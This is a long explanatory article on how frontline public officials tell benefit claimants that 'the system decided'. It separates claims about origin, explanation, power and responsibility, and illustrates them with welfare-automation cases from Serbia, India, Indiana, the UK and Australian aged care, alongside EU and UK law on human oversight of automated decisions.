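# "Computer says no": frontline officials who attribute public decisions to the system

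## How an automated decision reaches a claimant through an official

"Computer says no" is a British catchphrase for a refusal that a member of staff attributes to a computer. It comes from *Little Britain*, a BBC sketch show that Matt Lucas and David Walliams wrote and performed. Walliams played Carol Beer, a bank clerk and later a travel agent, who first appeared on television on 19 October 2004. When a customer asked for something reasonable, Beer typed at her keyboard and always replied, "Computer says no." A 1970 East German film has a segment called "Der Computer sagt: nein", but the idiom dates from the sketches, as Rory Sutherland (2026) points out in *The ‘airport effect’ that’s ruining modern life*. He compares it with "jobsworth", British slang for a person who hides behind petty rules. *SAA's computers seem to be stuck on 'no'* (2009), an article in the South African newspaper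 Independent on Saturday, applied the phrase to an airline's customer care department.

Beer's customers could have tried another bank, but people who need a benefit or a permit usually have only one office to go to. In those offices, the phrase has come to mean something more serious than bad service. Kit Fotheringham's *‘Computer says no’*, a post on a University of Bristol blog, discusses whether automation in the public sector serves the public interest.

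A frontline official tells a claimant that a decision came from the system, and often adds that nobody at the counter can explain or change it. A frontline official is anyone who deals directly with claimants for a public body, including caseworkers, assessors and contracted call-centre staff. A claimant is a person who applies for or receives a benefit, service or permission that the body decides on. An automated decision is an outcome that software produces by applying rules or a statistical model to recorded data, whether or not a human signs it off. Whether the official's remark is true, and whether it would be an excuse if it were, depends a good deal on what happened before the claimant got to the counter.

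### From the form to the counter

To decide on a benefit that depends on income and household size, the office first needs data. The claimant enters some in a web form, or an official types them in from paper or an interview, and others come from other public bodies. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, the Dutch scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe a student grants agency that used income data from the tax authorities and personal data from municipalities. Preparing the data also takes human judgement. Someone has to decide whether a lodger belongs to the household, or whether last month's overtime is regular income, and the software receives only the answer.

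Data may also fail to arrive. The American state of Indiana signed a $1.4 billion contract with the computer company IBM to replace face-to-face eligibility decisions with online applications and private call centres. According to the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, documents were lost or damaged in faxing and scanning, and calls for telephone interviews came hours or even days late. Staff who had to clear a backlog then ended people's benefits for "failure to cooperate", which could mean missing a call or hanging up after 50 minutes on hold. One deaf woman lost food stamps and public health insurance because she could not complete a telephone interview. Eubanks counts more than 700,000 people who went without services in the first three years. Recession, floods and wider eligibility had more than doubled applications, so the figure is not a count of software errors, but the individual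 cases show how staff could treat a gap in the record as grounds for refusal.

Once the data are in, the software applies its rule or model, and no official needs to be present. The people who shaped the outcome did so months or years earlier, when they wrote the rule or picked the model. South Africa's social security agency has relied on automated vetting of broadly this kind to identify who is eligible for its Social Relief of Distress grant, launched in May 2020. The country's High Court found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), and the government has appealed.

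Software or an official then records the outcome, usually as an amount or a refusal, together with a reason from a fixed list of codes. In New Zealand, thousands of applications for food grants over six years were recorded as refused because food was "not an essential need". *When the Welfare System Gets It Wrong, an Apology Is Not Enough* (Huhana Hickey, 2026) reports the ministry's explanation that staff had picked the wrong code and that the refusals themselves were not necessarily wrong. That may well be true, but an official who later opened such a file and read out the reason would have unknowingly told the claimant something false.

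The office then sends the claimant a notice. In a highly automated office, the software generates the notice from the record, and no official reads it first.

The claimant speaks to somebody only at this stage. The official who takes the call may have had no part in the earlier steps and may see little more on the screen than the notice contains. Peter Hupe, who studies frontline work in government, describes front-office staff who sit behind a screen and whose primary task may be to refer people to someone in a back office. If the claimant lodges a formal objection, another official reviews the case and may override the outcome by replacing it with a different one. Whether frontline officials can also do this depends on the law, the software and their managers, and varies between offices.

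People design the system, and after that a person may still interpret and enter the facts, pick a reason code, or handle a question or an objection. An office can automate any of these steps without automating the others, which is one reason "the computer decided" is so hard for a claimant to assess.

### A rule, a score and a signature

The remark is ambiguous in another way as well, since the "computer" may have done rather different things.

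The software may have applied a fixed rule. If the income limit for a household of two is 1,500 a month and the record shows 1,620, the software refuses the claim. The same data always give the same result, and anyone who has the rule and the data can work out the result on paper. The rule may be harsh or based on a bad reading of the statute, but a person can still state the reason for the refusal.

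A statistical score, by contrast, comes from a model that developers fit to past cases. The model uses the facts of a new case to calculate a number, such as an estimated probability of 0.7 that a claim contains an error. The number reflects how closely the claim resembles earlier ones that contained errors, and does not establish that this claimant made one. The score is not yet a decision, because somebody has to choose a cut-off and decide what happens above it. When a score exceeds 0.6, one office might automatically stop the payment, at least for the time being, while another might send the file to an investigator to decide.

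In human sign-off, software proposes an outcome, and an official approves it. The proposal may rest on a rule or a score. The decision formally belongs to the official, who may contribute very little to it. By the early 1980s, Bovens and Zouridis write, the Dutch officials legally responsible for assessing student grants "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer had proposed. Nor does involving an official always make decisions more accurate. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000) in comparable agencies, where the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system (software that encodes specialist rules) supported the whole decision. Most errors arose where the system covered only part of the decision, because civil servants relied too heavily on the system.

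### Lipsky: policy made at the counter

Research on frontline officials usually starts from Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which predates most of this software. Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers, judges, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public make policy as well as carry it out. He called them street-level bureaucrats, and his argument rests on their discretion. Discretion is the freedom the law gives an official to choose among outcomes in light of a person's circumstances, but Lipsky also used the word for the latitude officials have in practice because superiors cannot watch them or the rules are unworkable. Each official decides many individual cases with a good deal of freedom, and together those decisions make up what the agency actually does, whatever the legislature intended.

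Lipsky thought that detailed rules would not end this discretion. Welfare regulations in the United States were encyclopedic and changed constantly, so officials could enforce only some of them and had to use their discretion to choose which. He gives the example of hospitals for American military veterans, whose rules barred treatment of outpatients except those who needed tests before an expected admission. Doctors seem to have got round the ban by using this exception for patients they never expected to admit. When the hospitals introduced an outpatient scheme, one of them took 148 patients into it in five months, while the number in the pre-admission category fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients moved directly from the old category to the new one.

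In Lipsky's account, street-level bureaucrats have too many cases and too little time, so they sort people into types and favour those who cooperate. Some also deny that they have discretion, which he called "a common way to limit responsibility". His examples included "It's the law" and "That's the way things are", remarks that resemble "Computer says no", which became a catchphrase about 25 years later. Lipsky thought such remarks were sometimes a tactic for deflecting claims and sometimes a sincere and rigid belief that helped officials live with the gap between the job they wanted to do and the one they could do.

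He also saw that the remark could be accurate. In the late 1960s, when campaigners pressed American welfare workers to make large numbers of discretionary grants for furniture and similar items, welfare departments across the country abolished the grants. Until then, a worker who said "I can't" about a furniture grant was denying a power they had, but afterwards the statement was true.

### Bovens and Zouridis: discretion moves to the designers

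Two decades later, Bovens and Zouridis argued that the street-level bureaucrat had almost disappeared from some agencies. Their main example was the Dutch student grant. Officials had once known many applicants personally and judged them one by one, not always fairly. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. After seeing a student arrive by car, the head of the department decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

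The ministry began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print what officers had decided. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and the officers' room for judgement shrank until they could do little more than press a button. In 1986 a new statute set out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officers. They entered the forms, and the computer produced and printed a decision with no further contribution from them. A person assessed the case only if the student objected. Later the students began to enter the data themselves, and the form processors started to disappear too.

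Bovens and Zouridis named three stages in this history. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials handle each case and computers at most keep records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still have some part in individual cases, but they work through templates and decision trees that do most of the assessing. In a system-level bureaucracy, computers handle routine cases without human involvement. The remaining staff build and manage the system, explain it to the public at help desks, or deal with objections.

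On their account, discretion in the last stage moves to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turn a statute into code, because statutes contain vague terms and somebody has to give each a definite meaning. The designers of the student grant software had to do this for travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected the interpretation they built into the algorithm. A designer's misreading of the law affects every case the rule applies to, whereas an allocating officer's misreading affects only some.

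Bovens and Zouridis saw real gains in automation, such as software that "will not look out the window" to see whether the applicant has come by car. But they worried about its rigidity. Under the old Dutch traffic law, a driver who could show convincingly that a road sign had been missing might get a lower fine from the public prosecutor. Under the automated system of 1990 that was no longer possible, because the law did not allow it and the agency was not equipped for it. Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses, through which citizens could point to circumstances the algorithm did not take into account, and public access to the decision trees.

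They also limited the thesis to large "decision-making factories" that handle thousands of cases under laws with an if/then structure, and left open whether anything similar would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. Lipsky had these jobs in mind when he doubted that society would hand such decisions to machines, so the two accounts conflict less than they first appear to.

### What the software leaves behind

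Later researchers have mostly asked whether frontline officials really lose their discretion. Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, reviewed the then small literature and found two lines of argument. The "curtailment thesis" is that technology reduces or abolishes frontline officials' discretion, and the "enablement thesis" is that it gives both officials and citizens new resources to act with. The findings of Paraciani and Rizza (2025) fit neither thesis very neatly. Digitalised policies gave frontline officials more information for assessing people's situations, but the officials used the digital tool only in part and continued to favour the traditional relationship with their clients. Hupe notes that officials in classrooms, hospitals and business inspections still meet citizens face to face.

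This counts against extending Bovens and Zouridis's thesis to every public office that uses computers, though the thesis still holds for student grants and speeding fines, where frontline officials more or less lost their discretion. Software that sets the amount of a benefit can still leave an official free to decide how to describe a claimant's household, which code to enter, or whether to mention that the claimant may object.

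## What officials told claimants, and the four claims it contains

When an official tells someone who has just lost a benefit that "the system decided", the statement usually implies four claims: software produced the outcome, the official can't explain it, the official can't change it, and the official isn't responsible for it. It is a mistake to accept or reject these claims together, because each depends on different facts.

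### Four separate claims

The *origin* claim is that the outcome came from software. Its truth depends on whether the software calculated the outcome or only flagged a record that a person then acted on.

The *explanation* claim is that the official cannot explain the outcome. Even when this is true of the person at the counter, someone else in the office may know the reason.

The *power* claim is that the official cannot change the outcome, which can mean several things. The official may lack the legal authority to make or change the decision. They may lack the technical ability, because the software does not accept a different outcome. Or they may have both but lack organisational permission, because a manager's instruction, a monitoring system or a contract prevents the change. A claimant who hears "I can't" has no way of knowing which of these applies.

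The *responsibility* claim is that the official is not responsible for the outcome. Officials often leave the claimant to infer this. It is the only one of the four claims that is not purely factual, since two people could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the official is to blame.

Any of the four claims can be true while the other three are false. Suppose software has cut a payment because the record shows a lodger. The official can read the rule on her screen, knows that the lodger has moved out and is free to override the result, but it is late on a Friday and she leaves it. The software produced the outcome, but she could explain it and change it, and it is partly her doing because she left it alone.

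Some of the four claims can be true even when no computer is involved. If a colleague refused a claim by hand and left no note, the official who answers the phone cannot say why. If she could reopen the case but decides not to bother, only the explanation claim is true. If she refused the claim herself last week and remembers why, but the law now lets only an appeal panel change the result, only the power claim is true. In a third case, a colleague refused the claim yesterday and left full notes, and the official on duty today explains the refusal, sees that it was wrong and reverses it. She can honestly say that the refusal was not her doing, even though she could explain and change it.

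In practice, the claims support one another. An official who cannot change an outcome, for example, has a better case for being blameless than one who can. But the origin claim, which officials state most readily, gives the others very little support, because a person may still be allowed to correct a figure that a computer produced. The other claims need their own evidence, and disputes are often about just one of them, such as explanation in Arkansas home care and power in Australian aged care.

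### "The new system from Belgrade"

Some of the clearest reports of officials attributing decisions to the system come from Serbia. The country's Social Card Law took effect in March 2022 and created a registry of people who apply for or receive social assistance, with data from the tax administration, the interior ministry and other public bodies. For Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023), researchers interviewed 21 recipients in depth, all of whom had lost support since the law came in. Most said that social workers had attributed decisions to the "new system", and one reply came up repeatedly: "There is nothing I can do, it's the new system from Belgrade that decided."

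The first half of that sentence is a power claim and the second half is an origin claim. "From Belgrade" places the decision in the capital, away from the local Centre for Social Work, and so comes close to stating the responsibility claim. The sentence contains no explanation claim.

Strictly speaking, the origin claim was false, because a person ended the benefit after software picked out the case and supplied the data. According to Amnesty International, the registry periodically checks for discrepancies between a household's data and the eligibility criteria. When it finds one, it notifies a social worker, grading the notification red, yellow or green by urgency. The social worker is then supposed to investigate and decide.

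But the social workers had some basis for saying that the system decided. The law treats the registry as the authoritative source of data for their decisions, and a claimant who disputes an entry has to get it corrected in the database it came from. If an official must take an entry as true and the eligibility rule then leaves no discretion, the official has little left to decide. "The system decided" was wrong as a description of the formal procedure, but it may have been a fair account of how the procedure worked in practice.

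Officials disagreed about the power claim. Amnesty's researchers interviewed four social workers and spoke to other staff at the centres. Some said it was technically impossible to override a notification. Others said they were reluctant to contradict one because the ministry could now see everything they did and might punish them for using their discretion. The ministry insisted that deciding was social workers' "autonomous responsibility". Claimants therefore heard more or less the same "I can't" from all of these officials, although it had at least two meanings even within this small group.

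Staff could give a reason in some cases but not in others. Bogdan, a father of four in Belgrade, was told that he had too much money in his bank account, some 90,000 dinars (about €770). He said he had no bank account. Staff could tell him nothing about it and said that getting proof was his job. Dinko, whose household of nine lost its assistance in April 2023, was told straight away that the registry showed his father owned two cars. Dinko said the family had sold the cars for scrap years earlier, but his father had never deregistered them. A social worker told Amnesty that before the registry, staff would have assumed that several cars in the name of somebody in extreme poverty had been sold for scrap and never deregistered.

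Dinko's official could explain the decision but Bogdan's could not, though both worked with the same registry. Written notices often gave officials little information. Context's *As Serbia adopts digital welfare system, the poorest miss out* cites an Amnesty finding that many people received letters that referred only in general terms to data from an "electronic database". The ministry seemed to concede the explanation claim when it maintained that social workers did not need to know how the system worked to do their job.

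Social workers claimed that Belgrade was responsible, but in at least one case the ministry there blamed a social worker. The daughter of a woman called Mirjana died in February 2023, and a human rights organisation paid 20,000 dinars into Mirjana's account to help with the funeral. The registry flagged the money as income, and she lost her assistance. In November she learned that her second appeal had succeeded. The ministry told Amnesty that the cause was "a social worker error" and that errors in the data were not possible. Amnesty had her complete file and stood by her version of events.

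The interviews are fairly strong evidence of what recipients heard, since people in two cities described similar replies. They are much weaker evidence of what the social workers were able to do, and the few officials who spoke to Amnesty gave different answers on that point. The interviews also cannot show how common such cases were, because everyone in the sample had lost assistance. A person whose social worker noticed the scrapped cars and left the benefit in place would not have been included.

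Officials in Serbia seem to have kept describing their work this way. A 11 Initiative's *Social Card continues to push poor people out of the social protection* (June 2026) relays social workers' complaints that the system keeps them from examining a case directly and in time, and imposes decisions on them. A 11, a Serbian legal aid organisation that wants the law repealed, paraphrases these complaints, so this is weaker evidence than a transcript. By its count, more than 60,000 people lost social assistance in the law's first four years, and 1,818 appeals were lodged. Hearing that nothing can be done may well deter claimants from appealing, but a fifteen-day deadline and a shortage of legal aid would also keep the number down. Neither figure measures how many people heard an official blame the system.

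### A car in Telangana

Officials in the Indian state of Telangana formally had more freedom. Since 2016 the state has used software called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for subsidised food. It searches up to 30 government databases for records that appear to belong to the same person. If a close enough match indicates that a claimant breaks a rule, such as the one against owning a four-wheeled vehicle, the software marks the claimant as ineligible. Officials had to consult this result before deciding, but could depart from it if they gave reasons and evidence. These details come from *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an Al Jazeera investigation that appears on the site of its partner, the Pulitzer Center.

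Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. Officials cancelled her food card in 2016, left her renewal application unanswered for about four years and then rejected it because her family supposedly had a car. They told her the algorithm had rejected her. It had wrongly matched her husband Syed Ali, who pulled a rickshaw, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. A local charity helped her find the vehicle's registration number and trace the real owner.

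When she brought in this evidence, officials agreed that the algorithm had made an error. They then said her family's income was over the limit, which was untrue, according to the investigation.

Until that meeting, the origin claim was about half right. The software had made the false match, and officials had accepted it without visiting her home, although the rules let them reject it. After the meeting, the car could no longer justify the refusal, but the refusal stood. The income figure may have come from another faulty record or from an official. Either way, if the computer had been the only obstacle, one would expect officials to have changed the outcome once its error was admitted.

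Bee's case also complicates the explanation claim, because it shows that officials can know the recorded reason for a decision without knowing whether it is true. SQ Masood, the activist who first took the excluded families' case to India's Supreme Court, said that people could once get answers from local officials, but "now the officials just don't know". Bee's officials could tell her that the problem was a car, and because this reason was so specific, she was eventually able to disprove it. But they apparently could not tell her, or did not try to find out, that the car belonged to somebody else.

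The Supreme Court ordered the state in April 2022 to recheck cancelled cards in the field. By July, officials had processed 205,734 of the 491,899 applications they received and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent of those processed. The investigation compares this with the government's assurance that the software attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 percent of cases. The two figures measure different things, because the 7.5 percent covers refusals on any ground, and only among people who applied for a recheck. Still, the approvals show that thousands of families had probably gone without food they were entitled to. Al Jazeera's reporters confirmed the false match in all three of the petition's cases that they visited. It is unknown how many of these families heard that an algorithm was to blame.

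Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in Telangana's information technology department, said that the old in-person checks depended on officials' discretion, were opaque and led to corruption. By that reasoning, the state should want officials who cannot change the outcome, and an official who says "I can't change it" is describing a system that works as designed. But Telangana's rules still let officials disagree if they justified it, which made disagreeing more work than going along.

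### "Failure to cooperate" in Indiana

When Indiana refused people, its formal reason was "failure to cooperate", which did not attribute the decision to the official or the computer. Sheila Perdue, a deaf woman who lost her food stamps and health insurance after a telephone interview, received a notice giving that reason.

According to ACLU of Indiana's *Indiana Supreme Court Ruling Provides Neediest Hoosiers*, Perdue told the interviewer that she could not hear properly over the phone and asked to be seen in person, but was refused. She then gathered every document she could, took them to the help centre in Anderson and asked staff to check that she had given them what they needed. They refused too, and the notice came months later. NPR's *'Automating Inequality'* describes another case, taken from Virginia Eubanks's book of that name. Omega Young had an appointment in the autumn of 2008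 to renew her health insurance. She called her local office to say that she was in hospital with ovarian cancer, but lost her benefits for the same supposed failure.

In both cases, someone working for the programme had heard the fact that should have mattered. Evidence from staff helps explain why nobody acted on it. Eubanks writes in Scientific American's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse* that about 1,500 state employees moved to private jobs in regional call centres. Caseworkers who had each looked after a set of families now worked through a queue of tasks from across the state, and every call went to the next available worker. Fred Gilbert, a retired caseworker with more than 30 years' experience, told her for The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?*, "We became slaves to the task system." Eubanks adds in that article that eligibility workers no longer had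 the authority to act independently to help a client get verified.

If that is right, a worker in Indiana who said "I can't" was often telling the truth, but the computer was not the main reason. Although software handed out the tasks, the state and its contractors had decided that no worker would have a caseload or be able to act alone. The explanation claim would often have been true as well, since a worker who had never seen a file before, and would probably never see it again, could explain little about it. In 2012 the state's Supreme Court held that the notices were unconstitutional because applicants could at best deduce from them why the state had refused, according to the summary in Indiana Office of Court Services' *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012). The court also held that the state could lawfully refuse food stamps to people who really did fail to cooperate.

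The origin claim would have been the weakest. Eubanks reports that performance targets meant to speed up decisions gave call-centre staff an incentive to close cases, and that these staff had too little training for the problems they faced. A worker who ended someone's benefits to meet a target was under pressure, but could not truthfully have said that the computer had done it.

Eubanks notes that until the welfare rights movement of the 1960s, white caseworkers used vague rules about a "suitable home" to keep Black families off public assistance. Taking power away from frontline officials can protect some claimants, but in Indiana it mainly left people who had a good reason for missing an appointment with nobody to tell who could act on it.

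### When the computer really did decide

The origin claim is much better supported for Universal Credit, a British benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. Griffiths reports in *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making* that the benefit's core processes, including assessing entitlement and calculating payments, have moved from human decision makers to automated systems. For most employees, the monthly payment adjusts automatically to the earnings employers report to the tax authority.

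The calculation counts the wages a person receives in a given month and ignores how often the person is paid. If two pay packets arrive in the same month, it treats the person's earnings as having doubled and cuts the benefit. Human Rights Watch describes a claimant it calls Janet, whom the system wrongly treated as having earned twice her regular wage. An official who told Janet that the computer had set her payment would have been right.

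The same official could have given an explanation. "Two wages came in during one month, so the system counted both" fully explains such a cut, and a person can check it against a bank statement. Jenny Eriksson Lundström, a researcher quoted in Uppsala University's *Complex decisions require human skills* (2025), says of Swedish administration that rule-based tools add transparency in simple cases, because it is clear which factors count. With software of this kind, the explanation claim is harder to defend if the origin claim is true.

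The Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, used case studies from claimants to examine what they learned about payment decisions and their right to challenge them. Its report, *Computer says 'no!'*, argues that claimants can easily spot a mistake only if somebody properly explains the basis of the decision. A person who sees only a lower payment cannot tell that an early payday caused it.

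Late or incorrect payroll reports from employers delayed or reduced some people's Universal Credit payments and could take weeks to put right, according to Human Rights Watch's *The disastrous roll-out of the UK's digital welfare system*. A wage slip may convince a jobcentre official that the reported figure is wrong, but the official may still be unable to enter the right one. In that situation, the official understands the mistake, and the dispute is about whether they have the power to correct it.

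Jobcentre staff did not choose the monthly calculation. For years the government resisted changing it, arguing that a change would need expensive human intervention and would undercut the aim of automating the benefit. Human Rights Watch reports that an appeal court ordered a fix for people on regular monthly salaries, but this did not help people with irregular pay or more frequent paydays. The official could honestly say that the cut was not her doing, but blaming the computer would be a poor explanation, because the software applied the rule it was given. The University of Bath's *Drowning Not Waving* observes that IT systems can do harm even when they function as intended. A claimant who is told that the computer is to blame will probably assume that something has broken, when in fact the rule needs changing.

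### What officials say about their own role

Claimants can report what an official said to them, but not how the official understood the job. *The Computer Says No!* (2016), by Elin Wihlborg, Hannu Larsson and Karin Hedström, is the study closest to the catchphrase in both title and subject. It is a case study of how automated decision-making affected professionals in Swedish national agencies. Using ideas of legitimacy and professional competence, it suggests that an official can ally with either the automated system or the citizen.

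One official says "the system decided" in order to end the conversation, while another says it as an apology and then explains how to object. Both make the same claim about the decision's origin, but only the first treats the outcome as settled. A case study can show that both positions are possible, but not how many officials take each.

Hedström also led a research project on citizens' trust in electronic government. Örebro University's *The computer says no!* introduces the project with a *Little Britain* sketch in which a girl comes to hospital to have her tonsils out. The receptionist insists that she is there for a hip replacement, because the computer says so. The sketch is an excellent example of an alliance with the system, because the computer only holds a wrong booking and the receptionist decides to insist on it.

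Caseworkers in Ontario, Canada, by contrast, seem to have worked around their system. A UN expert on extreme poverty, quoted by Amnesty International, found that an automated system for social assistance there had produced 1,132 errors in eligibility or payments. The system also made decisions very difficult to understand, and reportedly led caseworkers to "resort to subterfuge" so that claimants got fair treatment. These caseworkers would have had good grounds for saying "I can't explain it". But they had evidently found unofficial ways to change what the system did, so "I can't change it" could at most have meant that their managers didn't allow it.

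Other research also suggests treating the power claim with caution. Busch (2017) found that technology did not unduly influence officials' discretion in a Norwegian court, because institutional factors limited its effect. These included the social complexity of the cases and the advocacy skills of caseworkers, according to Agneta Ranerup and Helle Zinner Henriksen's summary of his study in *Digital Discretion*. A court is a favourable setting for this result because its staff expect to argue about individual cases, unlike call-centre workers with a queue and a target. But the officials Paraciani and Rizza studied also kept some distance from their digital tool.

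The Serbian social workers told Amnesty that they investigated the cases the registry flagged, but frequently deferred to its data even after establishing that the data were wrong. Amnesty attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over other information, including one's own judgement, and partly to staff being unable to change the data. Their inability to correct the record, together with the fear of sanctions that some staff described, seems a better explanation than automation bias, because a person who has checked an entry and found it false no longer trusts it. That would mean these officials made the power claim knowing that the outcome was wrong.

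Interviews with officials may also be unreliable, as Lipsky's account of frontline work suggests, because people asked about a decision that hurt somebody have a reason to describe themselves as powerless. A ministry likewise has a reason to say that its officials were free to decide. In Serbia, officials and the ministry each gave the account that suited them, though both may have been sincere. Deciding between the two accounts requires the wording of the law, the options the software offers on the screen, and the instructions managers gave, which neither claimants nor officials can supply from memory.

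## Whether law, software and managers let staff change the decision

An official can replace the software's decision only if she has the legal authority, the technical ability and her organisation's permission to do so. She may lack any one of these even when she has the other two.

Suppose a caseworker thinks a claimant should receive 360 a month, but the software has calculated 300. If a regulation fixes the amount at 300, paying 360 would be unlawful even if her screen accepted it, and the office might later demand the payment back. If the regulation lets her add 60 for hardship but the amount field is locked, she has the authority to pay more but cannot do so from her desk. If the law and the software both allow the addition, but her manager has banned it and checks every week who has made one, she can help the claimant only by disobeying.

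The law is the firmest of these obstacles. Staff can often get round a locked field, for example by sending a request to a back office, and caseworkers in Ontario seem to have found several ways to do it. An official can also defy a manager and take the consequences. But she cannot give herself a legal power to change the decision.

The obstacles also differ in who can remove them. A manager can lift an instruction in an afternoon, a software change may have to wait for the next release, and usually only a minister or a legislature can supply missing legal authority. A claimant who is told only "I can't" therefore does not know whom to press for a change.

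The official may also not know whether the law, the software or a manager is stopping her from changing the decision. Most staff learn the law from manuals and training, so a legal prohibition and a manager's preference can look identical to them. In the two Australian cases below, officials followed procedures that other people had supposedly derived from a statute. The aged care procedure seems to have matched the law, but the unemployment benefits procedure did not, and for more than two years nobody told the officials that they had a choice.

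### What counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Without some further test, a public body could avoid the article by having a clerk approve every outcome.

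The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data-protection authorities, closed that gap in guidelines it adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The person who carries it out must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

"Authority" clearly includes legal authority and, on any sensible reading, organisational permission, since a reviewer who would lose her job for disagreeing has only formal authority. The guidelines do not mention technical ability, but a reviewer who cannot enter a different outcome cannot change the decision. "Competence" adds a requirement that the three conditions leave out, because an official might be free to reject a risk score but unable to tell when it is wrong.

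The United Kingdom has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person from their data. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

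The Act also changed the rules for decisions that fail the test. The EU rule prohibits them by default. British public bodies may now generally take significant decisions by software alone, provided they tell the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

A clerk who only presses "approve" should fail both tests. The tests could give different results for an official who gathers all the facts with skill and care but then has to accept the software's result. She would fail the European test because she lacks the authority to change the decision, but someone could plausibly argue that her involvement was meaningful. Neither law binds Australian agencies, but the argument over aged care in Australia has been about officials in almost exactly this position.

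### Aged care: a button that assessors must not use

Support at Home pays for services that help older Australians stay in their own homes. It began on 1 November 2025 under a new Aged Care Act. An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm turns the answers into a classification, which sets the level of funding. An assessment delegate then makes the formal decision. A delegate is an official authorised by law or by a minister to decide on the public body's behalf.

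The instructions to these staff appear in *Dot points on override* (2026), a bundle of internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law. On 31 October 2025, the day before the new scheme began, the department planned to announce a revised assessment manual. Under the manual, staff could override the tool only to recommend short-term help, such as restorative care, end-of-life care or transition care, or to recommend residential care, as long as they were not also recommending ongoing home support. They had to accept the level of ongoing home support that the tool produced, so they could not move someone from level 3 to level 4, for example.

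The department said the law left it no choice. Delegates must classify people by the criteria, methods or procedures the rules prescribe. The criteria for each level are in section 81-10 of the Australian Government's *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025), registered five weeks before the scheme started. The department read that section as allowing only the ongoing level the tool produced, and it assured assessment organisations that it had "clear legal guidance". It blacked out the legal advice in the papers it released, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

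One email in the bundle makes the reading look less obvious than that assurance suggests. On 19 October an official explained to colleagues that the Rules set out the first two layers of the algorithm but not the regression equations in the third, which are formulas, fitted to data, that give each factor a weight. Someone with only the Rules therefore could not have worked out the level that a delegate supposedly had to accept. The email does not show that the department was wrong, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that the law gives assessors no power to replace the result.

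The legal bar was a deliberate choice, not something the department discovered in October. *What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic's report on a Senate hearing, describes officials' evidence that the government decided to remove the override in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. "The legislation doesn't permit it" was a true answer to an assessor who asked why she could not change a level, but it was also a little like "the computer decided", since the government itself had chosen the policy and made the rules.

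The software still had an override function, which asked the assessor for a reason. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports that an override function promised in early guidance was gone before the tool went live. The internal papers give a slightly different account, in which the function remained but the department withdrew permission to use it for ongoing home support. That is arguably more confusing for staff than having no override function, because an assessor who is asked for a reason might suppose that a good enough one would be accepted.

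To find out who had made this mistake, the department planned to monitor use of the function regularly from 1 November and to raise any use outside the guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised to be "supportive and educational" while everyone adjusted. Even so, an organisation that depends on a government contract has a reason to discourage its assessors from using the function.

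### What the department told its staff

The papers also contain prepared answers to questions that staff might ask. According to one, assessors could not override the result for First Nations people, though they should consider using culturally appropriate assessment tools. Another question was whether the calculation would allow for hardship or other extenuating circumstances. The answer did not mention hardship, but listed what the algorithm takes into account: the person's functional abilities, how well their needs are already being met, and "compounding factors" that make a case more complex.

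Another question was what happens when the client, the assessor or the delegate disagrees with the result. According to the answer, the client could ask for a reconsideration within 28 days. It included no such option for the assessor or the delegate.

Delegates who found an error in an assessment could request a correction within 42 days of the decision. If an assessor has wrongly recorded that a man can shower alone, correcting that entry might raise his level without an override. But if every answer is accurate, there is nothing to correct, even when the level looks far too low. The assessor can describe the rest of the man's situation in free-text fields, which help her write his support plan, but the algorithm does not use them.

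An assessor who told a client "I can't change your level" was therefore describing her own powers accurately, but the department could change a decision on review. Liao reports 989 requests for review after the tool became mandatory in November 2025, compared with 170 in the 2024–25 financial year. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them. It upheld 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing.

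The department changed 59 percent of the 224 decisions that it either upheld or changed. That rate is high, but it is weak evidence about classifications in general, because people who ask for a review are likely to have unusually strong cases. The figures also don't distinguish reviewers who thought the algorithm's answer was wrong from reviewers who only corrected the data and ran it again. If reviewers have to apply section 81-10 in the same way as delegates, most of the changes probably came from corrected data.

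### The case for denying an override

The department's main argument is fairness between clients. The Medical Republic reports that Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate hearing that under the old system people with similar clinical needs had received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Around 20 to 25 percent of the old home care packages were approved at level four, but in some jurisdictions it was as high as 60 percent. Pugh said that some people got more than they needed and that $4 billion in unspent funds built up.

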